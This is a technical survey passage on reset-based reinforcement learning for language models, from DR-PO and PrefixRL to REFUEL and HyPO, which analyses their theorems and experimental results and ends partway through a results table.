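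*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to language models in a method called PPO++. For some samples, a frozen guide model writes an answer (the "roll-in"), and the policy being trained continues from a random point in it (the "roll-out"). The other samples start from the prompt, as in ordinary PPO. The guide was the supervised fine-tuned model, which the PPO pipeline already needs for the KL penalty.

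The theory behind PPO++ goes back to Kakade and Langford. If the policy could gain at most $\epsilon$ by changing a single token, averaged over the starting points, then its shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $H^2 C \epsilon$. Here $H$ is the length of an answer, and $C$ is the largest ratio, over all partial answers, of how often the best policy reaches one to how often the guide does. The guide must sometimes reach the partial answers that the best policy reaches, but it doesn't usually have to write good answers.

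In practice the gain was small. On the TL;DR task of summarizing Reddit posts, PPO++ won 55.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 54.3%, in one run each and with a Llama-2 model as the judge. Chang, Brantley and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which the policy often writes the beginning and the guide always finishes, and it won 49.0%. On a task of writing a sentence from a given set of words, the difference between PPO++ and PPO was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same method. The ten-choice example suggests the gain was small because the guide was also the model from which the policy started, so its partial answers were initially no better than the policy's own.

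### The DR-PO algorithm

DR-PO replaces the guide with a dataset. Chang and colleagues describe it with two sets of stored answers: labelled pairs for the reward model and unlabelled answers for the resets. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the labelled pairs, and start the policy as a copy of the reference policy.
2. Draw a stored answer at random from the unlabelled set.
3. Cut it at a random point and keep the text before the cut.
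4. Let the current policy continue from the cut to the end.
5. Score the result with the reward model and subtract a KL penalty for the tokens the policy wrote.
6. After a batch of such samples, update the policy and return to step 2.

For example, a stored summary might read "My dog barks at guests and I have a party on Saturday, what do I do?" If it is cut after "guests", the policy might continue with "and my landlord is complaining". The update does not use the stored ending.

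Step 6 can use any standard policy optimiser. The experiments used PPO, with the same settings as the PPO baseline. The theory uses natural policy gradient, which Chang and colleagues regard PPO as approximating. It first fits a function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the reward the current policy will end up with if it adds token $a$ to the text $s$. In their analysis, the policy chooses the first token after the cut only half of the time and the reference policy chooses it otherwise, so that the fit includes tokens the policy has come to avoid. The next policy is then

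$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\frac{\eta\beta}{1+\eta\beta}}\;\, \pi_t(a \mid s)^{\frac{1}{1+\eta\beta}}\;\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, Q(s,a)}{1+\eta\beta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. The formula blends the reference policy with the current one and tilts the result towards tokens with a high $Q$. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens equal probability, the current policy gives them 80% and 20%, $Q$ is higher by 1 for the first, and $\eta = \beta = 1$. The new probability of the first token is 77%. It goes down, even though the first token is the better one, because the best balance between reward and penalty in this case is 73%.

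### The guarantee

The main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^\star$ that the stored answers cover. Let $V$ be a policy's average true reward, $H$ the number of tokens in an answer, $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $T$ the number of updates. Up to constants, with high probability,

$$V(\pi^\star) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big(\sqrt{C_{\text{ans}}} + \sqrt{C_{\text{near}}}\big)\,\varepsilon_{\text{reward}} \;+\; 2H\sqrt{C_{\text{tok}}}\;\varepsilon_{\text{value}} \;+\; \frac{2H^{3/2}\, r_{\max} \log C_{\text{tok}}}{\sqrt{T}} \;+\; \beta H \log C_{\text{tok}}$$

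Each coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between two probabilities. $C_{\text{ans}}$ compares how often $\pi^\star$ and the reference policy generate the same whole answer. $C_{\text{tok}}$ compares how often they reach the same partial answer and add the same token. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest whole-answer ratio over all policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, including the trained policy.

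The error $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ measures the reward model's mistakes on answers like those in the data, and it shrinks with more labelled pairs. It is more harmful if $\pi^\star$ or the trained policy often writes answers that are rare in the data. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{value}}$ measures the mistakes in $Q$ and shrinks with more stored answers to restart from. The last two terms are the optimisation error. The first falls as training goes on, and the second comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy from fully reaching $\pi^\star$.

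In the ten-choice example, let $\pi^\star$ always write the good answer, which the reference policy writes once in 1,024 attempts. Then $C_{\text{ans}}$ and $C_{\text{tok}}$ are both 1,024, the reward error is multiplied by at least 32, and the value error is multiplied by 640. If a good answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, it takes about 19 million updates to bring the $1/\sqrt{T}$ term down to 0.1, whereas the summarisation runs described below processed a few hundred batches. The theorem is useful for identifying what matters and how the errors combine, but its numbers can't be used to plan a training run.

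DR-PO should do at least as well as any policy the data covers, apart from a shrinking error. If the stored answers cover only poor policies, DR-PO is guaranteed only to match those. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, that the function $Q$ can represent the policy's true prospects at every stage, and that the reference policy generated all the stored answers.

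The theorem does not prove that DR-PO is better than PPO, because it includes no matching result about how badly PPO must do. It does show where resets to the reference policy's answers could help, even though they bring no advantage at the start of training. A policy that always starts from the prompt stops visiting partial answers it has learned to avoid, including any it abandoned by mistake, and its value estimates for them go out of date. With resets, the policy keeps returning to any partial answer the reference policy might have written.

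### The claimed rate

Chang and colleagues state that the numbers of labelled pairs and unlabelled answers DR-PO needs to come within $\epsilon$ of $\pi^\star$ grow roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the shortfall $\epsilon$ would take about four times as much data. However, their own formulas suggest that both numbers grow faster than this.

The corollary to the theorem requires a number of labelled pairs proportional to

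$$\frac{C_{\text{ans}} + C_{\text{near}}(B)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad B \propto \frac{1}{\epsilon^3}$$

Here $B$ is the KL radius within which $C_{\text{near}}$ takes the worst case. Halving $\epsilon$ makes the radius eight times larger, which can increase $C_{\text{near}}$, and the rate is $1/\epsilon^2$ only if $C_{\text{near}}$ stays constant. Chang and colleagues remark that $C_{\text{near}}$ is finite for any finite radius, but even a small KL divergence allows very large ratios. If the reference policy writes some answer once in a million attempts and a new policy writes it 5% of the time, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.5 while the ratio is 50,000. With a fixed vocabulary and a length limit, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the probability of the reference policy's least likely answer, so the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate eventually holds as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

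The cube may partly be an artefact of the proof, which adds $r_{\max}/\beta$ to the possible KL divergence at each of the $T$ updates. The update formula allows a tighter limit, because each update divides the accumulated tilt by $1 + \eta\beta$ before adding more. The log-ratio of any single token therefore never exceeds $r_{\max}/\beta$, however long training lasts. Since $\beta$ is proportional to $\epsilon$ in the corollary, the radius would then grow only as $1/\epsilon$. The ratio for a whole answer could still grow exponentially as $\epsilon$ shrinks, because the log-ratios of its tokens add up.

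The detailed proof also needs more unlabelled answers than the main text suggests. It divides them into $T$ batches and uses one batch for each update, which adds to the value error a factor of $T$ that the main text omits. Since $T$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, the total number of unlabelled answers grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, and halving the shortfall takes sixteen times as many. This matters less in practice, since the reference policy can easily write more unlabelled answers.

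### Summaries of Reddit posts

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on human-written TL;DR summaries and trained a reward model of the same size on preference pairs. They then trained policies with PPO and DR-PO for one pass over about 117,000 posts, and with DPO on the preference pairs. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries with human-written ones on 600 random test posts. The table gives averages over three runs.

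| Method | Win rate against human summaries | Reward model score | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% | −0.51 | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | – | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 1.17 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 1.52 | 16.8 |

DR-PO's win rate was almost 8 percentage points higher than PPO's, and it did not move noticeably further from the reference policy. With 600 comparisons, a win rate in this range has a standard error of about 2 points per run, and the three runs varied by about as much, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. DPO had a lower win rate than either and moved more than twice as far from the reference policy, which is consistent with the weaker KL control that Song and colleagues describe.

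It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from resets, because that depends on how strong the PPO baseline was. *Efficient Policy Optimization Techniques for LLMs* (Brantley, 2024), a set of talk slides by a co-author of DR-PO, includes a later comparison by an overlapping team on the same task with the same size of Pythia model. PPO had a win rate of 67.4% in that comparison, less than 3 points below DR-PO's result. That PPO policy had moved further from the reference policy, to a KL divergence of 27, so DR-PO may still be better at a given KL divergence. A direct comparison between DR-PO and a PPO baseline that strong would settle how much resets help.

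Chang and colleagues also varied the reset share, the fraction of training samples that start from a stored partial answer. At 0 the method is ordinary PPO, and at 1 every sample starts from a stored partial answer, as in the main results. They trained one policy at each setting.

| Reset share | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 60.7% | 1.14 | 15.1 |
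| 0.25 | 61.7% | 1.28 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 1.28 | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | 64.3% | 1.25 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 68.5% | 1.47 | 16.7 |

They conclude that any amount of resetting beats PPO. At a share of 0.25, however, the improvement is 6 comparisons out of 600, which is within sampling error, as is the drop between 0.5 and 0.75. The rise from one end of the table to the other is probably real, but its shape in between is unknown, and single runs cannot establish that 1 is the best setting.

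The study used GPT-4 instead of human judges and told it to assess accuracy, coverage and coherence. In the one verdict that Chang and colleagues print, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's longer summary because the human one was "too abbreviated". They do not report average lengths, so a difference in length could account for part of the gap between the methods. They also print two other DR-PO summaries, both close copies of the post's title. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a policy that had learned to repeat titles might do well with a judge that checks for the main points. The reward model matched only 66% of the preference labels on this task.

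### What the policy restarted from

Chang and colleagues present DR-PO as a way to reuse the preference dataset, arguing that answers labellers preferred are informative places to start. Sun (2024), another co-author, describes an earlier version, DR-PG, the same way in a talk abstract. In the theory, however, DR-PO restarts from unlabelled answers that the reference policy wrote. In the main experiment, on summarisation, it restarted from human-written reference summaries, which belong to a separate part of the TL;DR data. Chang and colleagues used the preference pairs to train the reward model and the DPO baseline, but DR-PO never continued from either answer in a pair.

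The source of the text matters a good deal, as the ten-choice example suggests. GPT-4 preferred the human summaries to the supervised model's in about two thirds of comparisons, so a human-written beginning probably put the policy in a better position than its own would have. The only direct evidence is in Brantley's slides, which give GPT-4 win rates of 62.3% for PPO, 64.4% for PPO++ and 70.2% for DR-PO. PPO++, which restarts from the reference policy's own text, gained about 2 points over PPO, and DR-PO, which restarts from human text, gained almost 6 more. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of DR-PO's advantage came from the human summaries and not from restarting.

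This comparison is uncertain because the slides report no error margins for PPO++. The chart may also mix two judges, since two of its other figures match results that Chang, Brantley and colleagues had obtained with the Llama-2 judge. But the ordering makes sense, and it is a problem for reusing preference data. The answers in preference pairs usually come from models, often from the reference policy or something close to it, so resets to them would resemble PPO++ more than the DR-PO runs. Using only the preferred answer of each pair should help somewhat, though both answers may be poor.

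The comparison with PPO was also unequal in its use of the human summaries. Both policies started from a model fine-tuned on them, but only DR-PO kept using them throughout training. Chang and colleagues did not include a natural control, which would be PPO with an added imitation loss on the same summaries.

### Forced tokens

In the code printed in the paper's appendix, resets happen while the policy is generating a summary. For each sample chosen for a reset, the code picks a random length, from one token up to all but the last token of the human summary. At each position up to that length, it sets the score of every token except the human-written one to minus infinity, so the policy can only output the human-written token. The policy then generates the rest without this constraint. For a 40-token summary, the code forces between 1 and 39 tokens, and 20 on average.

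With a reset share of 1, the policy never chose the first token of a summary during DR-PO training, except on the rare posts whose human summary was shorter than two tokens. At test time, it had to write whole summaries.

The routine forces tokens during generation, so they appear in the policy's output as if the policy had chosen them. In the algorithm as Chang and colleagues state it, only the steps after the cut enter the training batch, so the forced tokens should not affect the update. But the printed routine has no mask to exclude them from the loss, so whether they received a gradient depends on the surrounding training script.

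Whether PPO trains on the forced tokens matters because it changes what the method learns. If it trained on them, then whenever a summary scored better than expected, the update would tend to make its human-written beginning more likely. DR-PO would then be partly imitation, with more weight on the human text that led to good scores. That might work well, and it would explain how the policy learned to begin a summary, but it would be a different method from the one the theory analyses. Cornell-RL's *Dateset Reset Policy Optimization* (2024), the paper's code repository, is a modified copy of an existing reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work. It was last updated ten minutes after it was created, and its notes say only that more information is "coming soon".

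### News articles and dialogue

A policy that always continues human summaries of Reddit posts might overfit to their style. Chang and colleagues tested this by having the trained policies summarize news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, with no further training. DR-PO won 12.0% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, PPO won 8.5% and DPO won 6.0%. A model fine-tuned on the news data won 10.5%. DR-PO's summaries also had the greatest word overlap with the human summaries.

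There is no sign here that DR-PO overfits more than PPO. But the win rates are low for every method, and if the sample was again 600, DR-PO and PPO were only about 21 wins apart. The news test is also still a summarization task, so it provides little evidence of how a policy trained with resets would perform on a different kind of task.

The other experiments used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues to train Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Over three runs, DR-PO had the highest GPT-4 win rate at each size. DR-PO and PPO both improved more than DPO from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. All the win rates were between about 15% and 35%, so even the best policy lost most of its comparisons.

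This experiment comes closest to the original proposal, because the Anthropic dataset consists of preference pairs and has no separate reference answers. The policy presumably continued the chosen answers, but Chang and colleagues do not specify this. They also did not vary the reset share on this dataset or compare resets to chosen and rejected answers. That comparison would take little compute and would directly test whether the preference labels help to pick better starting points. The largest model in the study was small even by 2024 standards. A stronger policy makes more right choices on its own, so it may gain less from a good beginning unless the task is also harder.

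### Later work

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the summarisation result or a larger test of resets to preference pairs. *REBEL* (2024), by some of the same researchers, introduces a simpler alternative to PPO that trains the policy to predict the difference in reward between two answers. The method allows one of the answers to come from offline data, but in the summarisation experiments the current policy generated both. The paper lists using offline datasets through resets as an open question.

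Later methods have mostly used resets in other settings. REFUEL restarts conversations at an intermediate turn, and PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), restarts from partial solutions to hard reasoning problems. PrefixRL draws on solutions already known to be correct, which are much closer to the ten-choice example than a preference pair is. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cites DR-PO but is also about reasoning.

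## Whether training from partial answers improves answers written from scratch

A deployed model starts from the prompt alone, so training it to finish partial answers written by others helps only if the training also improves the openings it writes itself. DR-PO's results suggest that this can happen, but they do not show how the skill carries over. Most of the later evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

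### How PrefixRL works

Reasoning models usually learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a similar method. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer fails, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If starting from part of a solution raises the success rate to one in four, that chance rises to 90%.

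PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, applies this idea to problems the model almost never solves:

1. Sample the starting model on each problem until it produces one correct solution, and store that solution.
2. Cut the solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and attach each opening to the problem.
3. Train on the three prefixed versions and the original problem together. The policy writes the rest, and a program checks the final answer.
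4. Mask the gradient on the stored tokens, so that the policy learns only from tokens it wrote itself.

The main experiments used 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The strongest alternative was to fine-tune the model on the stored solutions and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the stored solutions. Its final accuracy on the original problems, without any prefix, was more than 45 percentage points higher. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference was 30 points.

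Those accuracies are on training problems, and the policy had seen up to 80% of a correct solution to each. The comparison is fair because the alternative had seen whole solutions, but new problems are a better test of general ability. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), PrefixRL led the baselines by 12 points at equal computation when each model had one attempt per problem. The lead grew to 18 points with eight attempts and 28 with 64.

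Fine-tuning seems to have done worse because it made the policy's output too uniform. Ordinary reinforcement learning then had few different attempts to learn from. PrefixRL kept most of the variety because it never trained the policy to imitate the stored text.

### What the theorems guarantee

Training on prefixed problems changes the objective, so it could in principle lead to a different policy. The consistency theorem in *Reuse your FLOPs* shows that any policy that maximises the combined objective also maximises accuracy on the original problems, if every stored solution is correct and the network can represent a policy that reproduces all of them with certainty.

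The theorem has a short proof. With 1,000 original problems and 3,000 prefixed ones, the policy that reproduces the stored solutions scores 4,000 out of 4,000. Any other policy that maximises the total must also score 4,000, so it must solve every original problem. The theorem holds only if the training mix includes the original problems. Without them, a policy could complete every prefixed problem perfectly and still write nonsense from the prompt alone. The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum, and real training stops well short of that.

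A second theorem concerns the amount of training needed. Let $\mu$ be the policy that reproduces the stored solutions, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $T$ the number of updates and $N$ the number of continuations sampled for each update. Up to constants, and with high probability,

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(T\,|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

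where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of value functions the method can choose from and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term falls with more updates and the second with more samples.

The proof averages the policy's losses over the positions in an answer when it should add them up. As a result, the bound has no factor for answer length, which the paper counts as an advantage over standard reinforcement learning. In the example of ten right choices, the untrained policy succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so its shortfall is 0.999, but the average over the ten positions is 0.1. For answers of $H$ tokens, adding up the losses multiplies the bound's first term by $\sqrt{H}$ and its second by $H$.

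The paper also estimates the KL divergence as roughly the logarithm of the number of attempts needed to find a solution, or about 7 for 1,000 attempts. This estimate is right for a policy that samples until it succeeds, but the theorem's $\mu$ always writes one particular solution, so the KL divergence depends on how likely the starting policy is to write exactly that text. If the solution has 10,000 tokens and the starting policy typically gives each one a probability of 80%, the KL divergence is about 2,200.

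These corrections weaken the bound, but its main conclusion still holds. In a worst case much like Rege's, the number of attempts a policy needs without stored prefixes grows exponentially with answer length, but it grows much more slowly with them.

### Back-generalisation

Training only on prefixed problems still raised accuracy on the original problems, which *Reuse your FLOPs* calls back-generalisation. This is the most surprising result, and the theory does not predict it.

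To isolate this effect, researchers trained the policy on answer openings within a fixed range of lengths and tested it on openings of every length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then for shorter openings, and finally for problems with no opening. When training used only very long openings, the policy still improved on problems with no opening, but it took more steps, up to 800 in one run.

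One explanation is stitching, in which the policy learns to finish from good midpoints and sometimes reaches such a midpoint by itself. Stitching alone can't account for much improvement if the midpoints are hard to reach. Suppose the policy in the ten-choice example learns to finish perfectly after six right choices. It still gets the first six right in only one of 64 attempts on average, so its success rate from scratch cannot exceed 1.6% unless its early choices also improve.

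Training changed how the policies began their answers. In one test, the team trained a policy on openings from a single solution and counted how often it used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about graphs that was a poor route to the answer. More than half of the openings mentioned the theorem, and at first the policy used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily over training, while a different strategy, which had appeared in under 2% of answers, became more common. The same changes appeared in the early parts of answers to the problem without an opening, which the policy had never trained on. At least on this problem, then, a poor strategy in the openings did not prevent the policy from moving to another one.

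Another experiment put a complete solution to one problem in the prompt before a different problem. Both could be solved by reasoning about how many connections each member of a group can have. Training on the second problem raised the chance of solving it within four attempts to 63%, compared with 18% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The chance of solving the first problem, whose solution had appeared only in the prompt, rose to 60%. Pairing unrelated problems brought no such benefit. The probability the policy gave to the text of the solution in the prompt hardly changed, so the policy had not simply memorised it.

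In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) defend a version of the stitching explanation. Their method puts a short opening from a human-written solution into the prompt and tells the model to build on it. They think this training helps the model solve problems without the opening because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, and so practise from points closer to the start. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase any of the opening. It did better on problems with the opening but worse on the same problems without it.

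Setlur is a lead author of both papers, and both explanations give a role to going back over earlier steps. They differ on whether the policy must reach similar midpoints by itself, or whether learning at one point directly changes its behaviour at others because it uses the same network throughout. The keyword experiment favours the second explanation, but it covered only two problems.

### Whose solutions to use

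The solutions can come from a model other than the one being trained. *Reuse your FLOPs* also trained the Llama model on openings from Qwen, which worked about as well as Llama's own and took fewer resources to collect. Training Qwen on Llama's openings produced smaller gains, probably because the weaker Llama model supplied less useful solutions. Training on very long openings from another model family also transferred poorly to problems given without an opening, even after 800 steps.

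Training from the openings of human solutions can also help, even when imitating the full solutions hurts. Qu and colleagues tested this on problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 128 times. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved 32.9% of them within 16 attempts, compared with 42.5% when training used human openings. Fine-tuning on the full human solutions reduced the share to 12.4%.

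*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hints written by the model itself led to better results than a method using hints from the stronger GPT-5.2, and suggests that the stronger model's hints gave too much away. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the source of the hints may not fully explain the difference in results.

### Results from other groups

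Prefixes also restore the training signal in other tests, but the results differ on how well the gains carry over. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), which tested two product-recommendation datasets rather than mathematics, 55% and 63% of groups had no signal at the end of ordinary training, and prefixes reduced those shares to 12% and 17%. This reduction makes learning possible but does not show that the policy improves without the prefix. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats restoring the signal and improving answers without hints as separate goals, and trains a model to write hints whose benefits are likely to remain once the hint is removed.

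Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, argue that masking the prefix does not remove the bias from training with hints. The masked tokens receive no gradient, but the policy still learns what to write after them. Their method, OC-GRPO, weights each token by the ratio of its probability given the problem alone to its probability given the problem and the hint. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, hinted successes get an average weight of 0.02 and hinted failures 1.98. This removes the bias in principle, but it also discards most of the credit for the successes that the hint made possible.

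They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 595 problems, chosen because the 7B model had failed each of them 64 times. The table gives average accuracy on three other problem sets, with one attempt per problem and no hints.

| Model | GRPO | PrefixRL | OC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 27.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| 3 billion | 23.5% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6% | 16.4% | 19.4% |

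Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models are less able to carry over what they learn from prefixes. But the PrefixRL results come from their own version of the method, and they ran the two smaller model sizes only once.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) found the opposite pattern with size, with the smaller model gaining more. Its method adjusts the prefix length during training so that about half of the answers succeed, then shortens the prefix to nothing. On held-out problems, it beat GRPO by 22 points with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 9 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. In the same study, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 30.1%, PrefixRL with fixed prefix lengths scored 36.2%, and the adjustable method scored 48.2%. Size alone therefore cannot explain the weak results in the table. The models, problems and prefix lengths all differed, and any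 of these could matter.

Removing the final shortening phase reduced Beliaev's result from 48.2% to 44.8%, still far above GRPO. Practice from the bare prompt helped, but most of the gain did not depend on it. The choice of which part of the solution to reveal also matters. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), hints aimed at the hardest steps gave an average score of 62.6, compared with 58.8 for hints taken from the first quarter of the solution, because the crucial step often comes later.

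### From correct solutions to preferred answers

Chosen answers may be incorrect, so they do not meet the assumptions of PrefixRL's consistency theorem. The theorem's conclusion could still hold, because a network flexible enough to continue as well as possible from every partial text can learn to continue a poor opening without getting worse at starting from the prompt. When the network or the training time is limited, these two goals compete. Incorrect answers weaken the second theorem more, because its proof then guarantees only a policy about as good as the one that wrote the stored answers.

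Training from prefixes will probably also help less in ordinary RLHF, because its main benefit is to provide a training signal when all the answers in a group would otherwise get the same score. This can happen on hard mathematics problems, where a checker gives most attempts a score of zero. It should be rare in ordinary RLHF, because a reward model gives almost every answer a different score.

A bad opening is also harder to recover from in a chat, where people read the whole reply, than in mathematics, where only the final answer counts and the policy can abandon a poor strategy partway through. Suppose a chosen answer begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The best continuation is a correction, and learning to correct mistakes is useful, but the best answer from scratch would not contain the mistake. Because the stored words are masked, the policy gets no direct signal to avoid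 them. Short replies and summaries also rarely revisit their openings, so the kind of transfer that Qu and colleagues describe may be weaker there.

Learned rewards add further uncertainty. Beliaev notes that the adjustable method needs a reliable checker and has not been tested with noisy rewards. A reward model might score a continuation highly for the wrong reasons, and the policy could then learn to repeat whatever earned that score in answers it writes from scratch. DR-PO's results suggest that training from partial answers can still improve answers written from scratch when the reward is learned, at least when people wrote the openings.

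### REFUEL and conversations the policy will actually have

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on DR-PO, argue in *Regressing the Relative Future* that prefixes should come from the current policy. Their argument concerns conversations with several turns, where a model's replies influence what the user says next. Suppose a stored conversation about holidays begins with the assistant asking about the user's budget. A policy that never asks this will not see the user's answer after deployment, so practice at continuing from it may be wasted. The policy also gets no practice at handling the consequences of its own earlier replies.

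Their method, REFUEL, has the current policy talk to a simulated user. It then returns to a random turn $h$ and generates a second version of the conversation from there. A reward model scores both complete conversations. Let $s$ be the conversation up to that turn, $y$ and $y'$ the two replies at that turn, and $r$ and $r'$ the final scores. The new policy minimises the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - (r - r')\right)^2$$

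where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If $\eta = 2$ and the first conversation scores 0.5 higher, the target for the gap in brackets is 1. The policy thus learns to prefer replies that lead to better conversations later, without a separate value function.

REFUEL is also guaranteed to match any policy its training covers, provided that it predicts the score differences accurately. Coverage here refers to the conversations the successive policies generate, not to a stored dataset. Gao and colleagues add that both the method and the proof could easily include stored conversations.

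In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model talked to a 70-billion-parameter one playing the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the untrained model in 500 tests. The table shows separately where the earlier turns came from and whether training covered only the last turn or any turn. The first three rows use REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends.

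| Turns trained | Source of earlier turns | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Stored conversations | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Last only | Current policy | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Any | Stored conversations | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Any (REFUEL) | Current policy | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Using the policy's own conversations raised the average by about 2.5 points in both comparisons. With last-turn training, the gain was 2.0 points for DPO and 3.7 points for RLOO, another policy-training method. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single comparison is decisive, but a real effect is likely because they all agree. Training on any turn helped about as much as changing the source of the conversations. Stored conversations did better on the first turn, where there are no earlier replies to differ from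 the policy's own.

A second experiment took the user's questions from existing datasets, so they no longer depended on the assistant's replies. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model, while training on any turn of stored conversations won 78.6%. On UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, REFUEL won 79.6% and training on any stored turn won 34.4%. Stored conversations alone can't explain the low 34.4%, because training on their last turn won 70.4%.

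### When each source is better

PrefixRL and REFUEL use prefixes for different purposes. PrefixRL starts the policy from partial solutions it could hardly reach on its own, and the stored solutions are valuable because they are better than what the policy usually writes. REFUEL prepares the policy for situations it will create itself. Its stored conversations had no comparable advantage, because nobody had selected them for leading to successes the policy could not otherwise achieve.

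Stored prefixes are the better choice when the policy almost always fails from the bare prompt and someone can verify that the stored text leads to a good answer. Examples include code that must pass tests and proofs that a program can check. Prefixes from the current policy suit long conversations and other tasks where early choices change what happens later. They also suit prompts the policy already answers fairly well, since its own partial answers are good enough to learn from.

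Most general preference data falls into this last group. Chat models can usually write a reasonable reply from scratch, and the stored answers often come from older or weaker models. A team could still use the openings of chosen answers as prefixes for the prompts where its policy does worst, after checking that those openings are sound. It should keep the bare prompts in the training mix and evaluate the policy on complete answers, because Qu and colleagues found that a policy can get better at continuing a given opening while getting worse at answering from scratch.

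## Combining stored pairs and fresh samples in one objective

A team can train on whole stored answers and whole fresh ones in the same run, instead of joining stored and fresh text through resets. The argument for this is that the stored pairs contain the human judgements, while the fresh samples show what the policy currently writes. Methods differ mainly in how they use the fresh samples. HyPO uses them only to measure how far the policy has drifted, so they need no labels. Other methods score them or turn them into new preference pairs.

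### HyPO: unlabelled samples for the KL penalty

DPO's pull towards the reference policy acts only on the stored answers, so its reverse KL divergence can grow without limit. Song and colleagues designed HyPO, short for hybrid preference optimisation, to fix this. Ideally, one would discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds some limit and choose the one with the lowest DPO loss from the rest. That is impossible in practice, so HyPO replaces the limit with a penalty:

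$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The DPO loss still contains $\beta$, and $\lambda$ is an additional setting. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of stored pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Let the current policy write answers to a batch of prompts.
3. For each fresh answer, compute the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.
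4. Use these log-ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence, and update the policy on both terms together.

The last step needs some care. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so changing the policy also changes which answers go into the average. If the code simply differentiated the average log-ratio of the sampled answers, it would miss this effect, and the resulting gradient would be zero on average. HyPO instead minimises the average of

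$$\log \pi(y \mid x)\cdot \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the code treat the log-ratio as a fixed number. The log-ratio then weights each answer's log-probability, and the average gradient exactly equals that of the KL divergence. Without the operator, the code would also differentiate the log-ratio, which would add an unwanted push towards more random answers.

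In the earlier summarisation example, very long summaries rose from 1% of the policy's output to 80%. Their log-ratio is $\log 80$, or about 4.4, so HyPO's penalty makes them less likely. If medium summaries had risen from 29% to 90%, their log-ratio would be about 1.1, and the penalty would discourage them too, but less strongly. The penalty opposes any drift, including improvements, because all the information about quality still comes from the stored pairs.

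Song and colleagues tested HyPO on the TL;DR summarisation task, training Pythia models for one pass over the preference pairs. The table gives averages over three runs, with GPT-4 judging the win rate.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
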